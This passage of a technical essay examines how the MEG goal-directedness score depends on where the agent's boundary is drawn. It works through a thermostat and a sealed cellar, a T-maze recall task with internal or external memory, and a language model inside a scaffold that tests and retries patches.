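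Absorbing and labelling can also give different scores. If the analyst returns the room to the environment and labels the sensor as a second decision alongside the switch, the score is 0.989, compared with 0.368 for absorbing the sensor. The controller receives only the sensor's reading, so the two must share a code, as the scout and runner mice do. The best-fitting model follows the code 95% of the time at each of the two steps. The real sensor and controller follow it at an average of 1.9 of the two steps, so the score is 1.9 × ln(0.95/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.05/0.5) = 0.989.

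### A sealed cellar

Now suppose an identical thermostat hangs in a sealed cellar whose temperature is always in the comfort band, although the weather outside is equally likely to be cold or hot. The thermostat's sensor reads the weather with 90% accuracy and its controller follows the reading, but the switch isn't connected to anything.

The cellar's thermostat scores zero at the two inner boundaries because its switch cannot affect the temperature. At the outer boundary, the system's output is always "in the band". Uniform guessing would predict this half the time, so the score is 0.693. The table compares the two systems and splits the predictability of each output into tracking and constancy.

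| System | Boundary | Tracking | Constancy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heated room | Controller | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Heated room | Controller and sensor | 0.368 | 0 | 0.368 |
| Heated room | Controller, sensor and room | 0 | 0.120 | 0.120 |
| Cellar | Controller | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| Cellar | Controller and sensor | 0.368 | 0 | 0 |
| Cellar | Controller, sensor and cellar | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

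The working thermostat scores higher than the cellar at both inner boundaries, but at the outer boundary the cellar scores nearly six times as high.

This happens because a thermostat adjusts its switch to keep the room's temperature steady. The switch setting varies with the starting temperature, but the room reaches the band equally often from a cold start and a hot one. Once the analyst includes the room in the system, the description no longer includes the switch's variation, only the room's steadiness. The cellar's temperature is even steadier, although the cellar has no working machinery.

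The psychiatrist and cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby treated this kind of steadiness as the mark of good regulation. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), he imagines testing two water-baths for a day against similar disturbances and choosing the one whose temperature record contains no information about what the disturbances were. The heated room doesn't meet this standard. If the analyst records its final state as too cold, comfortable or too hot, the analyst can tell from each failure how the run started. This adds 0.26 × ln 2 = 0.18 nats of tracking, whereas a perfect thermostat would have none.

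Ashby also describes two extreme ways to block a disturbance. A tortoise's shell is a passive barrier, while a fencer without armour has to see each thrust coming and parry it. Ashby regards the two as fundamentally the same. MEG distinguishes them only at the inner boundaries, because a parry has to match the thrust, whereas at the outer boundary only the result counts. The shell even has an advantage over a thermostat. As Ashby points out, a thermostat responds to a disturbance only once the temperature starts to change, so it cannot hold the temperature perfectly constant.

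The outer boundary is natural for some purposes. Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system as a closed physical system that contains both what does the optimizing and what it optimizes. Kenton and colleagues object that this definition doesn't specify which part is the agent and which is its environment. Telling the heated room and the cellar apart requires that information.

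### Which interventions separate them

An experimenter can tell the heated room from the cellar by interfering with the parts and counting how often each one's temperature ends up in the band.

| Intervention | Heated room | Cellar |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 100% |
| The experimenter sets the switch at random | 50% | 100% |
| The sensor gives the wrong reading every time | 20% | 100% |
| Heating and cooling swap places | 26% | 100% |

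The heated room's comfort depends on the switch, the sensor and the heater, unlike the cellar's. A stove left burning in the cellar would test the opposite weakness, because the walls would trap the heat and the unconnected thermostat could not remove it. In the heated room, a stove is just another cause of a hot start.

Recalculating the MEG score after an intervention does not always reveal the difference. When heating and cooling are swapped, the controller still scores 0.693 and the whole heated room still scores 0.120, because MEG does not depend on the direction of the effect. MacDermott and colleagues calculate MEG from a system's behaviour under its usual conditions and leave an extension to interventions for future work. They suggest it might distinguish true goals from spurious ones that fit the behaviour only in familiar conditions.

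Kenton and colleagues use the swapped heater as a test of agency. An existing thermostat does not adapt when the heater starts to cool the room, so by their definition it is not an agent. Designers who knew about the change would have built the thermostat differently, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They contrast this with a rock that happens to block a pipe as well as a designed plug would, but would not have been a different size if the pipe had been wider.

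By the same reasoning, a natural cave with a steady temperature fails the test, while a cellar dug for its steady temperature passes when its builders are included. The test therefore separates design from accident. It does not separate active from passive regulation, because the working thermostat and the cellar get the same verdict as each other, both on their own and with their makers included.

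### Finer temperatures and longer records

The score at the outer boundary also depends on how finely the analyst divides temperature. With ten possible levels instead of two, the ceiling rises from ln 2 = 0.693 to ln 10 = 2.303. Suppose that only one of the ten levels counts as comfortable. The cellar, which is always at that level, now scores 2.303. The heated room still succeeds 74% of the time, but the chance rate has fallen to 0.1, so its score is

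0.74 × ln(0.74/0.1) + 0.26 × ln(0.26/0.9) = 1.481 − 0.323 = 1.158

This is almost ten times the earlier score, for the same room and the same thermostat. If five of the ten levels count as comfortable, however, the chance rate is 0.5 again and the scores return to 0.120 and 0.693. The difference comes from the share of levels that meet the goal. An analyst could raise the score further just by extending the scale to temperatures that the room never reaches.

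MacDermott and colleagues warn that the choice between a two-valued and a fine-grained variable can affect MEG. Rajcic and Søgaard raise the related problem of how to tell whether a system is pursuing a goal or a more specific version of it. For the thermostat, the two versions might be "somewhere comfortable" and "exactly 20 degrees". These can get very different scores, partly because of the scale.

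Longer records raise the score at every boundary where it is not zero. If the room is cold or hot each hour independently of the hour before, the controller and sensor score 24 × 0.368 = 8.83 nats over a day. The ceiling rises in proportion, from 0.693 to 16.64, so the thermostat remains at 53% of it. The larger score reflects more evidence of the same behaviour. In a real house the hours are not independent, because a warm room tends to stay warm. The analyst would have to calculate the score backwards from the last hour with the soft Q-function instead of multiplying the hourly score by 24.

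### The jump to zero

The controller and sensor's score does not depend on how strongly the room responds to the switch, as long as it responds at all. In the table, the first column gives the probabilities of reaching the band with the correct setting and with the wrong one. β is the rationality parameter of the best-fitting model when the agent consists of the controller and sensor.

| Correct / wrong setting | β | Controller and sensor | Controller, sensor and room |
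|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 20% | 3.66 | 0.368 | 0.120 |
| 60% / 40% | 11.0 | 0.368 | 0.013 |
| 51% / 49% | 110 | 0.368 | 0.0001 |
| 50% / 50% | any | 0 | 0 |

A weaker heater shrinks the difference in expected utility between the two settings, just as a change of units would. A larger β compensates, and the model still predicts the correct setting 90% of the time. When the difference disappears, no β can compensate, and the score drops from 0.368 to zero. At the outer boundary, the score falls smoothly instead, because the room's weak response counts there as the system's failure.

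The jump makes the inner score hard to establish by experiment when the influence is weak. Telling 51% from 49% with reasonable confidence takes about 5,000 runs with each setting, and detecting a difference of a tenth of a percentage point would take about two million. With fewer runs, the data are compatible with both 0.368 and zero, and the score depends on whether the analyst draws an arrow from the switch to the room.

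Rajcic and Søgaard criticise how the measure treats goals that are out of reach. In a grid with no cheese, they argue, walking at random is as good a way to pursue cheese as any other. They accept that MEG gives zero in this case, but point out that no behaviour could score higher. They want a measure to distinguish being directed at a goal from being able to reach it. Cutting a thermostat's wire illustrates their complaint. The controller still responds to the same readings in the same way, but its score falls to zero.

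The zero is easier to defend if it is read as a lack of evidence for goal-directedness. With the wire cut, the thermostat cannot affect the room, so an observer cannot learn from the room's comfort whether the thermostat's settings serve a goal. MacDermott and colleagues caution that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness does not have to mean a lack of goal-directedness. Read this way, the zero leaves open whether the controller is goal-directed.

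Whether a system has any influence can depend on the description. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse whose every move leads to the same black hole, and argue that the verdict depends on how the analyst formalises the outcomes. A heater that can only move a room between 19 and 21 degrees poses the same problem. If the target is a comfort band that includes both temperatures, the switch cannot affect comfort and the controller scores zero. If the target is an exact temperature, the same controller can score up to 0.693.

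### Moving the target to frozen pipes

A thermostat's real purpose might be to stop the pipes from freezing. Suppose the pipes sometimes freeze when the room ends up too cold and never otherwise. The switch then affects the pipes only through the room's final temperature, so the score for the pipes cannot exceed the score for that temperature, by the theorem on pseudo-terminal goals.

For the controller and sensor together, the score for the pipes is 0.184, exactly half the 0.368 for the final temperature. It is the average of two cases. When the room starts cold, heating protects the pipes, and the model predicts the correct setting 90% of the time, which contributes 0.368. When the room starts hot, the pipes are safe either way, so the model's predictions are no better than chance and contribute 0. The score doesn't depend on how often a cold room leads to frozen pipes, as long as it sometimes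 does.

For the controller alone, the gap is wider, with a score of 0.23 for the pipes and 0.693 for the final temperature. A hot reading is wrong 10% of the time, so a controller whose only goal was to protect the pipes would heat after every reading. The actual controller cools after a hot reading, which is evidence against that goal. A high score for temperature therefore does not prove that the controller's purpose is to protect the pipes.

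### The thermostat in the philosophical literature

Philosophers have long used the thermostat as a borderline case of goal pursuit. Dennett allows that an observer can take the intentional stance towards it, predicting its behaviour from beliefs and desires. Jonathan Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993) says that, on this account, a thermostat closes its switch because it perceives that the room is below 65 degrees, wants it to be at 65 and thinks that closing the switch will raise the temperature. Dennett observes that the same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if someone attached it to different devices. So when the boundary contains only the controller, the goal that fits the controller depends on what lies outside it.

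Bennett thinks this is too generous. He proposes a "unity condition", under which talk of beliefs and desires is legitimate only if it brings together episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. An animal that looks for food in many ways, prompted by many kinds of sensation, meets the condition. A thermostat doesn't, because one kind of input always produces one kind of output and a mechanical rule covers every case. MEG has no such requirement, so the controller scores the full 0.693 for following a two-line rule.

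The difference arises because MEG compares the goal hypothesis only with uniform guessing. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares it with a mechanical alternative. It calculates the probability that a system is an agent, described by the goal it optimises, or a device, described by a rule from inputs to outputs. The thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if the temperature is too low" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. The mechanical rule also predicts the controller's choices perfectly, so a score of 0.693 is no reason to prefer the goal to the rule. Kenton and colleagues doubt that comparing description lengths can settle such cases, because the rule for a single two-way choice is already so short that a goal could not describe the behaviour more briefly.

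More recent papers still disagree about how agent-like a thermostat is. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) treats a system as if it were trying to maximise the probability of some goal event, and argues that a theory should explain in what sense even a thermostat behaves like an agent. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) places the thermostat below the minimum for being an agent. The thermostat has a set temperature and senses the effects of its own switching, but it only compares two temperatures and does not assess whether the difference matters.

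Abel and colleagues use the thermostat to argue that any such verdict depends on a frame of reference. In their account, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its outputs to its inputs, and whether a system meets each condition depends on a prior choice. For example, the controller heats after one reading and cools after another, so it adapts if any change of output counts as adaptation, but not if only a change in the rule it follows counts.

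Their example for goals is a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees. An observer could call this its goal, and they ask what would make such a goal meaningful. Under MEG, the thermostat's score depends on the target variable. Suppose the dial offers ten temperatures, the occupants request each equally often, and the room always reaches the temperature the thermostat sets. If the target is the room's temperature, the broken thermostat scores 2.303, the maximum, and a working one scores zero because it produces all ten temperatures equally often. If the target is whether the temperature matches the request, the broken thermostat scores zero because it succeeds 10% of the time, no better than chance, while the working one scores 2.303.

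## A reinforcement-learning policy: memory inside the agent or in the world

A thermostat responds only to its current reading, but other systems have to act on something they observed earlier, so they need a memory. An analyst can count that memory as part of the agent or part of the environment. Analysts usually count a neural network's internal state as part of the agent, and a notebook or a trail on the ground as part of the environment.

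A classic test of memory in reinforcement learning is the T-maze, which *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) credits to Bakker (2001). The agent learns at the start which way the reward lies, walks down a corridor and must turn that way at the end. The recall task below is a simplified version. A cue indicates left or right with equal probability. Later, at a junction that always looks the same, the agent turns left or right, and it succeeds if its turn matches the cue. The walk from the cue to the junction is automatic. One bit of memory stores the cue as "L" or "R", and the agent never makes a mistake.

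Something has to carry that bit wherever the analyst draws the boundary between agent and environment. In *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026), neural networks learned to copy an expert in a maze of this kind. Most of the networks that solved it carried exactly one bit about a two-way cue along the corridor. Several carried up to half a bit more, and all of them dropped the cue after the junction.

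### Five descriptions of a perfect policy

The agent succeeds in every run under all five descriptions.

| Description | Decisions | Inputs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless policy | Turn | Junction only | 0 |
| Memory inside the agent | Turn | Cue | 0.693 |
| Notebook that the environment fills in | Turn | Notebook | 0.693 |
| Notebook that the agent writes in | Writing and turn | Cue for the writing, notebook for the turn | 1.386 |
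| The same, with the cue also visible at the junction | Writing and turn | Cue for the writing, notebook and cue for the turn | 0.693 |

An analyst can easily choose the memoryless description by mistake. The MEG algorithm for Markov decision processes takes the current state as the input to each decision, and the analyst may use what the agent currently sees as the state. Since the junction always looks the same, every policy with that input succeeds half the time. The most random of these policies is uniform guessing, so the score is zero.

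This score is zero because the graph is missing an arrow. Without it, the graph has no path from the cue to the turn, which implies that the two are independent, but in fact they always match. If they were independent, the chance of twenty matches in twenty runs would be about one in a million. A few recordings are therefore enough to reject the graph, so its score is not evidence about the agent.

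When the memory is inside the agent, the analyst treats it as part of the policy, so the turn depends directly on the cue. The agent always makes its one binary choice correctly, which gives a score of ln 2 ≈ 0.693. When the environment fills in the notebook, the agent's input is the page instead of the cue. The page always agrees with the cue, so the score is again 0.693.

When the agent does the writing, the analyst labels it as a second decision, so the ceiling rises to 2 × ln 2 = 1.386. The score reaches this ceiling, as it did for the scout and runner mice, because a model that always succeeds cannot write or turn at random. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* that a team whose members cannot share everything they know is equivalent to a single player who forgets.

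The last description strictly applies to a slightly different maze, with a copy of the cue posted at the junction. The agent never uses this copy and still relies on its notebook. But a goal-pursuing model could use the posted cue instead, so writing in the notebook adds nothing to the score. The score falls by half, back to 0.693, as it did when the runner mouse could see the cheese.

### Why the fourth description has no unique model

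When MacDermott and colleagues prove that the maximum-entropy policy is unique in Markov decision processes, they rely on expected utility being a linear function of the policy. This is not so when the agent writes a note and later sees only the note. Let w_L and w_R be the probabilities of writing "L" after a left cue and after a right cue, and let t_L and t_R be the probabilities of turning left after reading "L" and after reading "R". Then

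success rate = ½ + ½ × (w_L − w_R) × (t_L − t_R)

The success rate is 1 when both differences are 1 or both are −1. In the first case the agent writes the cue and follows it. In the second it writes the opposite of the cue and then acts on the opposite of what it wrote. In a Markov decision process, two different, equally good policies can't both be the most random, because a suitable blend of them would be just as good and more random. Here, averaging the two policies makes all four probabilities ½ and lowers the success rate to ½, so both stay in the family.

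Game theorists call the underlying problem imperfect recall. In *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, Fox, MacDermott and colleagues (2023) define perfect recall as the condition that each decision's inputs include all of the agent's earlier decisions and their inputs. The cue is an input to the writing decision but not to the turn, so the agent is forgetful in their sense. Posting the cue at the junction restores perfect recall. The agent then sees the full state at both decisions, so the uniqueness theorem applies to the fifth description.

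Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, restricted their original framework to graphs with perfect recall, except for observations that no longer matter. When they modelled several agents, the constraints contained products of the agents' policies, much as they contain products of the writing and reading policies here. For that case, they used a search that improves one agent's policy at a time and may miss the best solution.

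MEG is still defined without perfect recall, because MacDermott and colleagues take the maximum over a whole set of policies, but it can be hard to calculate. Tewolde and colleagues describe expected utility under imperfect recall as a polynomial in the agent's choice probabilities, and finding the best strategy is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. Even the small recall task can stall a search that starts from uniform guessing. Both differences in the formula are zero there, so changing only the writing or only the reading does not improve the success rate.

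### What the doubling measures

The goal does not determine which code the agent uses. Suppose an observer knows that the agent always succeeds but considers the two codes equally likely. After seeing the cue, the observer gives each letter a probability of one half. Once the agent writes its letter, the observer knows the code and can predict the turn with certainty. For this one run, the gain over uniform guessing is 0.693 nats, not 1.386.

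Fox and colleagues call this kind of policy mixed, because it randomises once, at the start, over complete plans. The maximum-entropy family contains only policies that randomise separately at each decision, so it includes each code but not uncertainty about which code is in use. The MEG formula uses the code that best fits the data, with no penalty for choosing it in hindsight.

That loss is small over a long record. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a suitable setting, an "endless" T-maze in which corridors follow one another and each begins with a new cue that replaces the old one. If the agent keeps the same code throughout, an observer who doesn't know it at the start loses 0.693 nats in the first corridor and nothing after that.

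| Corridors | Memory inside | Agent writes, observer learns the code | Agent writes, MEG score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 1.386 |
| 2 | 1.386 | 2.079 | 2.773 |
| 10 | 6.931 | 13.170 | 13.863 |

So a consistent code is a real regularity, and after ten corridors the observer has earned nearly all of the extra score. But knowing the code only helps the observer predict what will be on the page, which doesn't need to be predicted when the memory is inside the agent. An agent with the opposite code would reach the goal just as often and get the same score.

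A careless agent shows how far the code can count on its own. Suppose it always writes the cue correctly but then ignores its notes and turns at random. It succeeds half the time, no more often than by guessing. The best-fitting model follows the code with probability 0.75 at each step. The agent always follows it when writing and half the time when turning, so the score is

1.5 × ln(0.75/0.5) + 0.5 × ln(0.25/0.5) = 0.608 − 0.347 = 0.262

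In a Markov decision process, the score here could not be above zero, because the score for a given goal depends only on the success rate. The same behaviour scores zero when the memory is inside the agent. The 0.262 nats it scores when the memory is in the world come entirely from the orderly way it writes to that memory.

Rewriting has an even larger effect. Suppose the corridor has ten steps and the agent has to choose the notebook's contents again at each one. The agent then makes ten writing decisions and one turn. If it always succeeds, it can't randomize any of them, so the score is 11 × 0.693 = 7.62. There are now 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally good combinations of codes, and an observer who knew none of them would still gain only 0.693 from a single run.

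A bigger notebook does not have this effect. If the page has room for three bits, the agent can write any of eight symbols, and the ceiling rises to ln 8 + ln 2 = 2.773. The most random perfect model uses four symbols for left and four for right, choosing at random within each set. It assigns a probability of one quarter to the symbol the agent actually writes, so the writing contributes ln 8 − ln 4 = 0.693 and the total score is still 1.386.

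None of these calculations depends on where the bit is physically stored. An analyst could label the storing of the cue inside a neural network as a decision and get 1.386, even though the memory is in the agent's own circuits. The score doubles because the analyst labels the memory as a decision instead of absorbing it.

### A memory that is right 90% of the time

If the memory sometimes fails, the failure counts as the agent's or the environment's, depending on the description. In each row below, the agent turns the right way in 90% of runs.

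| Description | Score |
|---|---|
| Memory inside the agent, wrong 10% of the time | 0.368 |
| Notebook that the environment fills in, wrong 10% of the time | 0.693 |
| Agent writes correctly, notebook garbles 10% of entries | 1.386 |
| Agent writes the wrong letter 10% of the time | 0.989 |

When the memory is inside the agent, the agent observes the cue and turns the wrong way one time in ten, so it scores 0.368, like the thermostat with its sensor counted as part of the agent. If the environment fills in the notebook, the agent's only decision is to follow the page. No policy could do better with that page, so the agent scores the full 0.693.

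If the agent writes the cue correctly and the notebook then garbles it, both of the agent's decisions are still the best available. Only the two codes reach 90%, the maximum possible with such a notebook. The score is therefore 1.386, nearly four times the score when the agent itself fails at the same rate.

The last two rows can describe the same physical system. The errors belong to the notebook if the analyst counts the letter the agent sends as the decision, and to the agent if the analyst counts the letter that ends up on the page. In the second case, the calculation is the same as when the thermostat's sensor and switch are treated as two decisions. The best-fitting model follows the code 95% of the time at each step, so it succeeds in 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of runs, while the agent succeeds in 90%. In a Markov decision process, the two success rates would have to be equal.

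Agents can also adapt to an unreliable memory, which makes them look less competent if the analyst counts the memory as part of the agent. *More Than Irrational* (2025) simulated agents that had to look at an object in one room of a T-maze and then find the matching object. With perfect memory, an agent looked once and went straight to the goal. With a 40% chance of losing the memory, it learned to collect more observations of the object, and with a 70% chance, it learned to go back and check again after it appeared to have forgotten. An agent with no memory skipped the room and guessed. Each policy is sensible given the agent's memory, but the extra trips would count as mistakes in a model that places a perfect memory inside the agent.

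### Memory as a set of actions

In *Learning Policies with External Memory* (1999), Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling studied reinforcement-learning agents that can set and clear bits in an external memory, which serves as a notebook, and see those bits along with everything else. They compare this to putting a book by the door to remember to take it to work. The learning program itself has no memory, and its policy responds only to what it currently sees.

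They draw two boundaries around the same machine. One encloses the whole agent, made up of memory bits and a learning program, and the other encloses only the learning program, which treats the bits as part of its environment. With enough bits, the best memoryless policy for the inner program makes the whole agent behave optimally. An analyst could score the inner program, counting writing to the bits as one of its decisions, or score the whole agent, bits included.

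Their main example is the load-unload problem, in which a cart has to drive from an unloading point to a loading point and back. The locations between the two look alike, and the cart cannot detect whether it is loaded, so between the two points it cannot tell which way to go. One bit of memory is enough to solve this. The cart sets the bit at the unloading point and drives right while it is set, then clears it at the loading point and drives left until it is back. Swapping the bit's two values would work just as well.

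Peshkin and colleagues ran two learning algorithms, SARSA and a simplified version of VAPS, on a track with five locations. Each algorithm had 50 runs of 1,000 trials. Most runs reached the optimal trial length of nine steps and stayed there. In a harder version, the track had a second loading point where the cart earned a penalty instead of a reward. VAPS still came close to the best policy, but SARSA did not, because it spread the blame for a wrong load over all the choices in the trial.

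The paper describes two ways to give an agent control of its memory. The first combines each ordinary action with every possible setting of the memory, so the agent acts and writes in the same step. The second adds one action for each bit, so writing takes a separate step. With two ordinary actions and three bits of memory, the first method gives the agent 2 × 2³ = 16 actions, and its goal-directedness score is at most ln 16 = 2.773 per step. The second gives it 2 + 3 = 5 actions, which lowers the maximum to ln 5 = 1.609 per step.

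Over a whole task, the second interface can have the higher ceiling. Changing all three bits and then moving takes one step with the first interface and four with the second, so the ceilings become 2.773 and 4 × 1.609 = 6.438. Peshkin and colleagues expected designers to prefer the second interface, because the number of options in the first doubles with every extra bit. Their experiments used one bit, with separate actions for setting and clearing it, which gave the cart four options, as many as the combined interface would have. The two interfaces are different programs, so switching between them is a physical change rather than a relabelling, even when the cart follows the same route.

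Agents had trouble learning to use binary memories, which Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *The act of remembering*, blame on the growing number of options and the freedom to write anything. In one of their tasks, an agent has to press a button that turns off gravity before it can easily reach a cookie. If it records that gravity is off before pressing the button, it will head for the cookie too soon. They proposed a memory in which the agent decides only whether to store its current observation. In the recall task, such an agent could not write the opposite of the cue, though leaving the page blank could still serve as a signal. *The act of remembering* also proves that an environment with a writable memory is a partially observable problem and shows that it need not be a Markov decision process, even when the memory can hold everything the best policy needs.

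Agents built on language models now commonly treat writing to memory as a decision. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) describes Memory-R1, a system that learns from task rewards whether to add, update or delete a memory entry, or do nothing. Ignoring what each entry contains, these four options raise the score's ceiling by ln 4 = 1.386 nats each time the system chooses.

In *Coding Agent Memory Post-Training II* (2026), a coding agent keeps notes in a file because the program that runs it periodically replaces its working context. Over 65 test episodes, the trained agent read back 329 of its 337 notes after exactly one replacement. It wrote 5.2 times per episode, compared with 1.7 before training. In the standard setting, the environment waits for the agent to write before replacing the context. The agent kept most of its success without that requirement. An analyst who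 treated the file as something the environment fills in would miss what the training had changed.

### A path on the floor as memory

An environment can also hold useful information when the agent has no action for writing it. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (April 2026) tested whether a visible path on the ground can replace part of an agent's internal capacity. They call an observation an "artifact" if it guarantees that the agent made some other observation earlier, as a folded page corner guarantees that the page was once unfolded. They prove that if a history contains an artifact, at least one earlier observation can be removed without losing information about what comes next.

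Their agents searched for a goal on a 13 × 13 grid. Each square had its own faint pattern of black and white pixels, and an agent could see the 3 × 3 block of squares around it. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and sent the agent back to the start. The simplest agents were linear learners, which estimate the value of each action as a weighted sum of pixels. Martin and colleagues varied the number of weights per action from 16 to 576 and trained each version with and without a visible path, using 30 random seeds. The table gives the average total reward.

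| Weights per action | No path | Shortest path visible | Fading trail of the agent's own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 184 | 6,467 | 250 |
| 64 | 1,921 | 6,969 | 2,029 |
| 256 | 6,842 | 9,697 | 7,599 |
| 400 | 6,434 | 9,272 | 7,639 |
| 576 | 7,784 | 9,514 | 8,085 |

A learner with 16 weights per action and a visible shortest path earned more than three times as much reward as one with 64 weights per action and no path. Martin and colleagues conclude that the path substituted for at most 48 weights per action.

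Under their definition, an agent externalises memory if it reaches some level of performance in an environment with artifacts, and every agent of the same design with equal or smaller capacity does worse in a copy without them. The experiments instead check whether a smaller agent with the path does at least as well as a larger one without it. Passing this test implies that the smaller agent meets the definition only if extra capacity never hurts performance, but in the grid without the path, the learner with 400 weights earned less reward than the one with 256.

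The definition of an artifact is both too strict and too broad for the recall task. A perfect notebook that shows "L" is an artifact of the left cue, but one that is right 90% of the time is not, because it doesn't guarantee that the cue was left. An agent can still use it to succeed in 90% of runs, and Martin and colleagues acknowledge that the theory leaves out partial information. The definition is too broad because it makes the junction an artifact of the corridor, which the agent must have walked through to get there, even though the junction reveals nothing about the cue. Similarly, an agent that always starts from the same square can infer from any other square it can distinguish that it has seen the start, so even the grid without a path seems to contain artifacts.

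It's also doubtful that the fixed path is a memory. The agent did not draw it, and it leads to a goal that a new agent has never visited, so it works more like a signpost. A linear learner has one weight for each pixel it can see, so with 16 weights it sees only a 4 × 4 patch in the middle of its view. About 10% of the background pixels are black, so if they are independent, the patch is completely white in 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 19% of squares. A path therefore helps the small learner see where it is, as well as sparing it from storing a route.

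Two further results partly answer this objection. The neural networks in the study always saw the full view. A three-layer network with 16 units per layer and a visible path earned 4,313, compared with 4,179 for one with 32 units and no path. This difference is in the same direction as the earlier one but much smaller. Paths that did not show the best route, and even a set of geometric landmarks, also let some smaller learners beat larger ones, so the agents are not simply following whatever path they see. This also fits the view that markings help agents tell places apart, which is different from remembering.

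The fading trail is more like a notebook, because the agent's own movements draw it. It met the test at 256 weights, where the learner earned 7,599, compared with 6,434 for a learner with 400 weights and no path. At 16 weights, the trail added only 66 to the reward, while the shortest path added over 6,000. Unlike the agents of Peshkin and colleagues, these agents had no separate writing action and no reward for leaving a trail. Each move changes both the agent's position and the trail, so there is no writing decision to label.

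### Removing a path and relabelling it

When Martin and colleagues remove the path from the world, the average reward with 16 weights falls from 6,467 to 184. Relabelling the path leaves it in place, so the agent behaves the same way and the average reward stays at 6,467, just as the expected return of a fixed policy in Jiang's analysis does not depend on the boundary. Only the MEG score can change. It could rise if the analyst counted the path as something the system had chosen, for the same reason as in the example of the gate that was always open.

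They also train a new agent after each removal, so their comparison measures how much extra capacity can make up for the missing path. Removing the path from an agent that had learned to rely on it would instead measure the agent's dependence on the path. The two measures can differ a lot, because a linear learner with 576 weights can learn to find its way without any path, while one trained with a path might fail to do so once the path is removed.

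If someone takes away the notebook in the recall task and the agent has no other record of the cue, retraining cannot help, because no policy can succeed more than half the time. The score is then zero whether the analyst counts the memory as internal, external or written by the agent. The memoryless description still gives zero, but now its graph is correct.

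## A language model in a scaffold that tests and retries

A language model only turns text into more text, so it needs a scaffold to fix a bug in a program. The scaffold is a second program that shows the model the code, runs tests on its proposed fixes and decides whether to call it again. It can count as part of the agent or part of the environment, like the notebook in the recall task, but unlike the notebook it also makes choices that affect whether the system reaches its goal.

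### Where to draw the line

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, describe a scaffold as a loop. It formats a prompt, passes on the model's tool calls, adds the results to the conversation history and repeats until it meets a stopping condition. They write the agent's overall policy as a combination of two policies:

π_overall(action | state) = f( π_LLM(action | state), π_scaffold(action | state) )

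The state is the task prompt plus the conversation so far. The agent includes both the model's policy, which chooses the model's words, and the scaffold's policy, which controls prompting, memory, the routing of tool calls and the order of work. Tools are part of the environment, so that every combination of model and scaffold has the same ones. Because f can be any function, the equation doesn't determine how much of an action to credit to the model.

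Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, further divides scaffolding into two kinds. Environment-independent scaffolding, such as a file system or command-line access, stays the same from task to task, while environment-specific scaffolding, such as a controller written for one family of games, does not. Terminology also varies. In Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*, "scaffolding" means the system prompt, tool descriptions and output format, and "harness" means the loop that calls the model and decides when to stop. Many researchers use the two words interchangeably.

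### Three tries at a patch

In this example, a program has a bug and there are four possible patches, one of which is correct. The model reads the code and picks the correct patch with probability 0.4. The scaffold tests each proposal without error, stops as soon as a patch passes, and allows up to three tries. The tries are independent, so the model may propose a failed patch again. If all three fail, the system outputs the last one. The system therefore succeeds with probability 1 − 0.6³ = 0.784.

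The target is whether the final patch is correct. The code is an input to every proposal, and it determines which patch is correct, so a perfect model would succeed on the first try. (Without that input, the best policy would be to try three different patches, which works only 75% of the time.)

Without the scaffold, the model makes one proposal. Its success rate s is 0.4, the chance rate c is 0.25, and the formula for a goal that is either met or not gives

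0.4 × ln(0.4/0.25) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.75) = 0.188 − 0.134 = 0.054

Now add the scaffold, treat the three proposals as the decisions and leave the scaffold in the environment. Random guessing gets three tries too, and all of them fail with probability (3/4)³ = 27/64, so c rises to 37/64 = 0.578. The score is

0.784 × ln(0.784/0.578) + 0.216 × ln(0.216/0.422) = 0.239 − 0.145 = 0.094

Finally, let the model and scaffold together be one system that reads the code and outputs a patch. It has one decision with four options, so c is 0.25 again:

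0.784 × ln(0.784/0.25) + 0.216 × ln(0.216/0.75) = 0.896 − 0.269 = 0.627

Adding the scaffold physically changes the system and nearly doubles the success rate, but the score rises by only 0.04 because retries also help a random guesser. Treating the scaffold as part of the agent makes the score almost seven times as high, even though only the description of the system changes.

The score of 0.094 is also a little lower than the language model's consistency would suggest. The model picks the correct patch with probability 0.4 on every try. A wrong patch matters less while tries remain, so the best-fitting maximum-entropy policy picks the correct one with probability 0.34 on the first try, 0.38 on the second and 0.47 on the third. Predicting 0.4 on every try would score 0.106, but that prediction isn't in the maximum-entropy family.

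### The retry rule

The jump from 0.094 to 0.627 comes from the retry rule, not from hiding the individual proposals. Suppose the analyst follows Ríos-García and colleagues, leaving the test runner in the environment as a tool but counting the scaffold's policy as the agent's. The agent then has two more decisions, because after each of the first two tests it either submits the patch or tries again. Random guessing now ignores the test results, so it submits a correct patch a quarter of the time. With c = 0.25 and s = 0.784, the score is 0.627, although all three proposals are still in the graph as decisions and the ceiling has risen to 3 × ln 4 + 2 × ln 2 = 5.545.

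So most of the extra score comes from the system not submitting a patch that has just failed its test, which is a very simple rule that random guessing doesn't follow.

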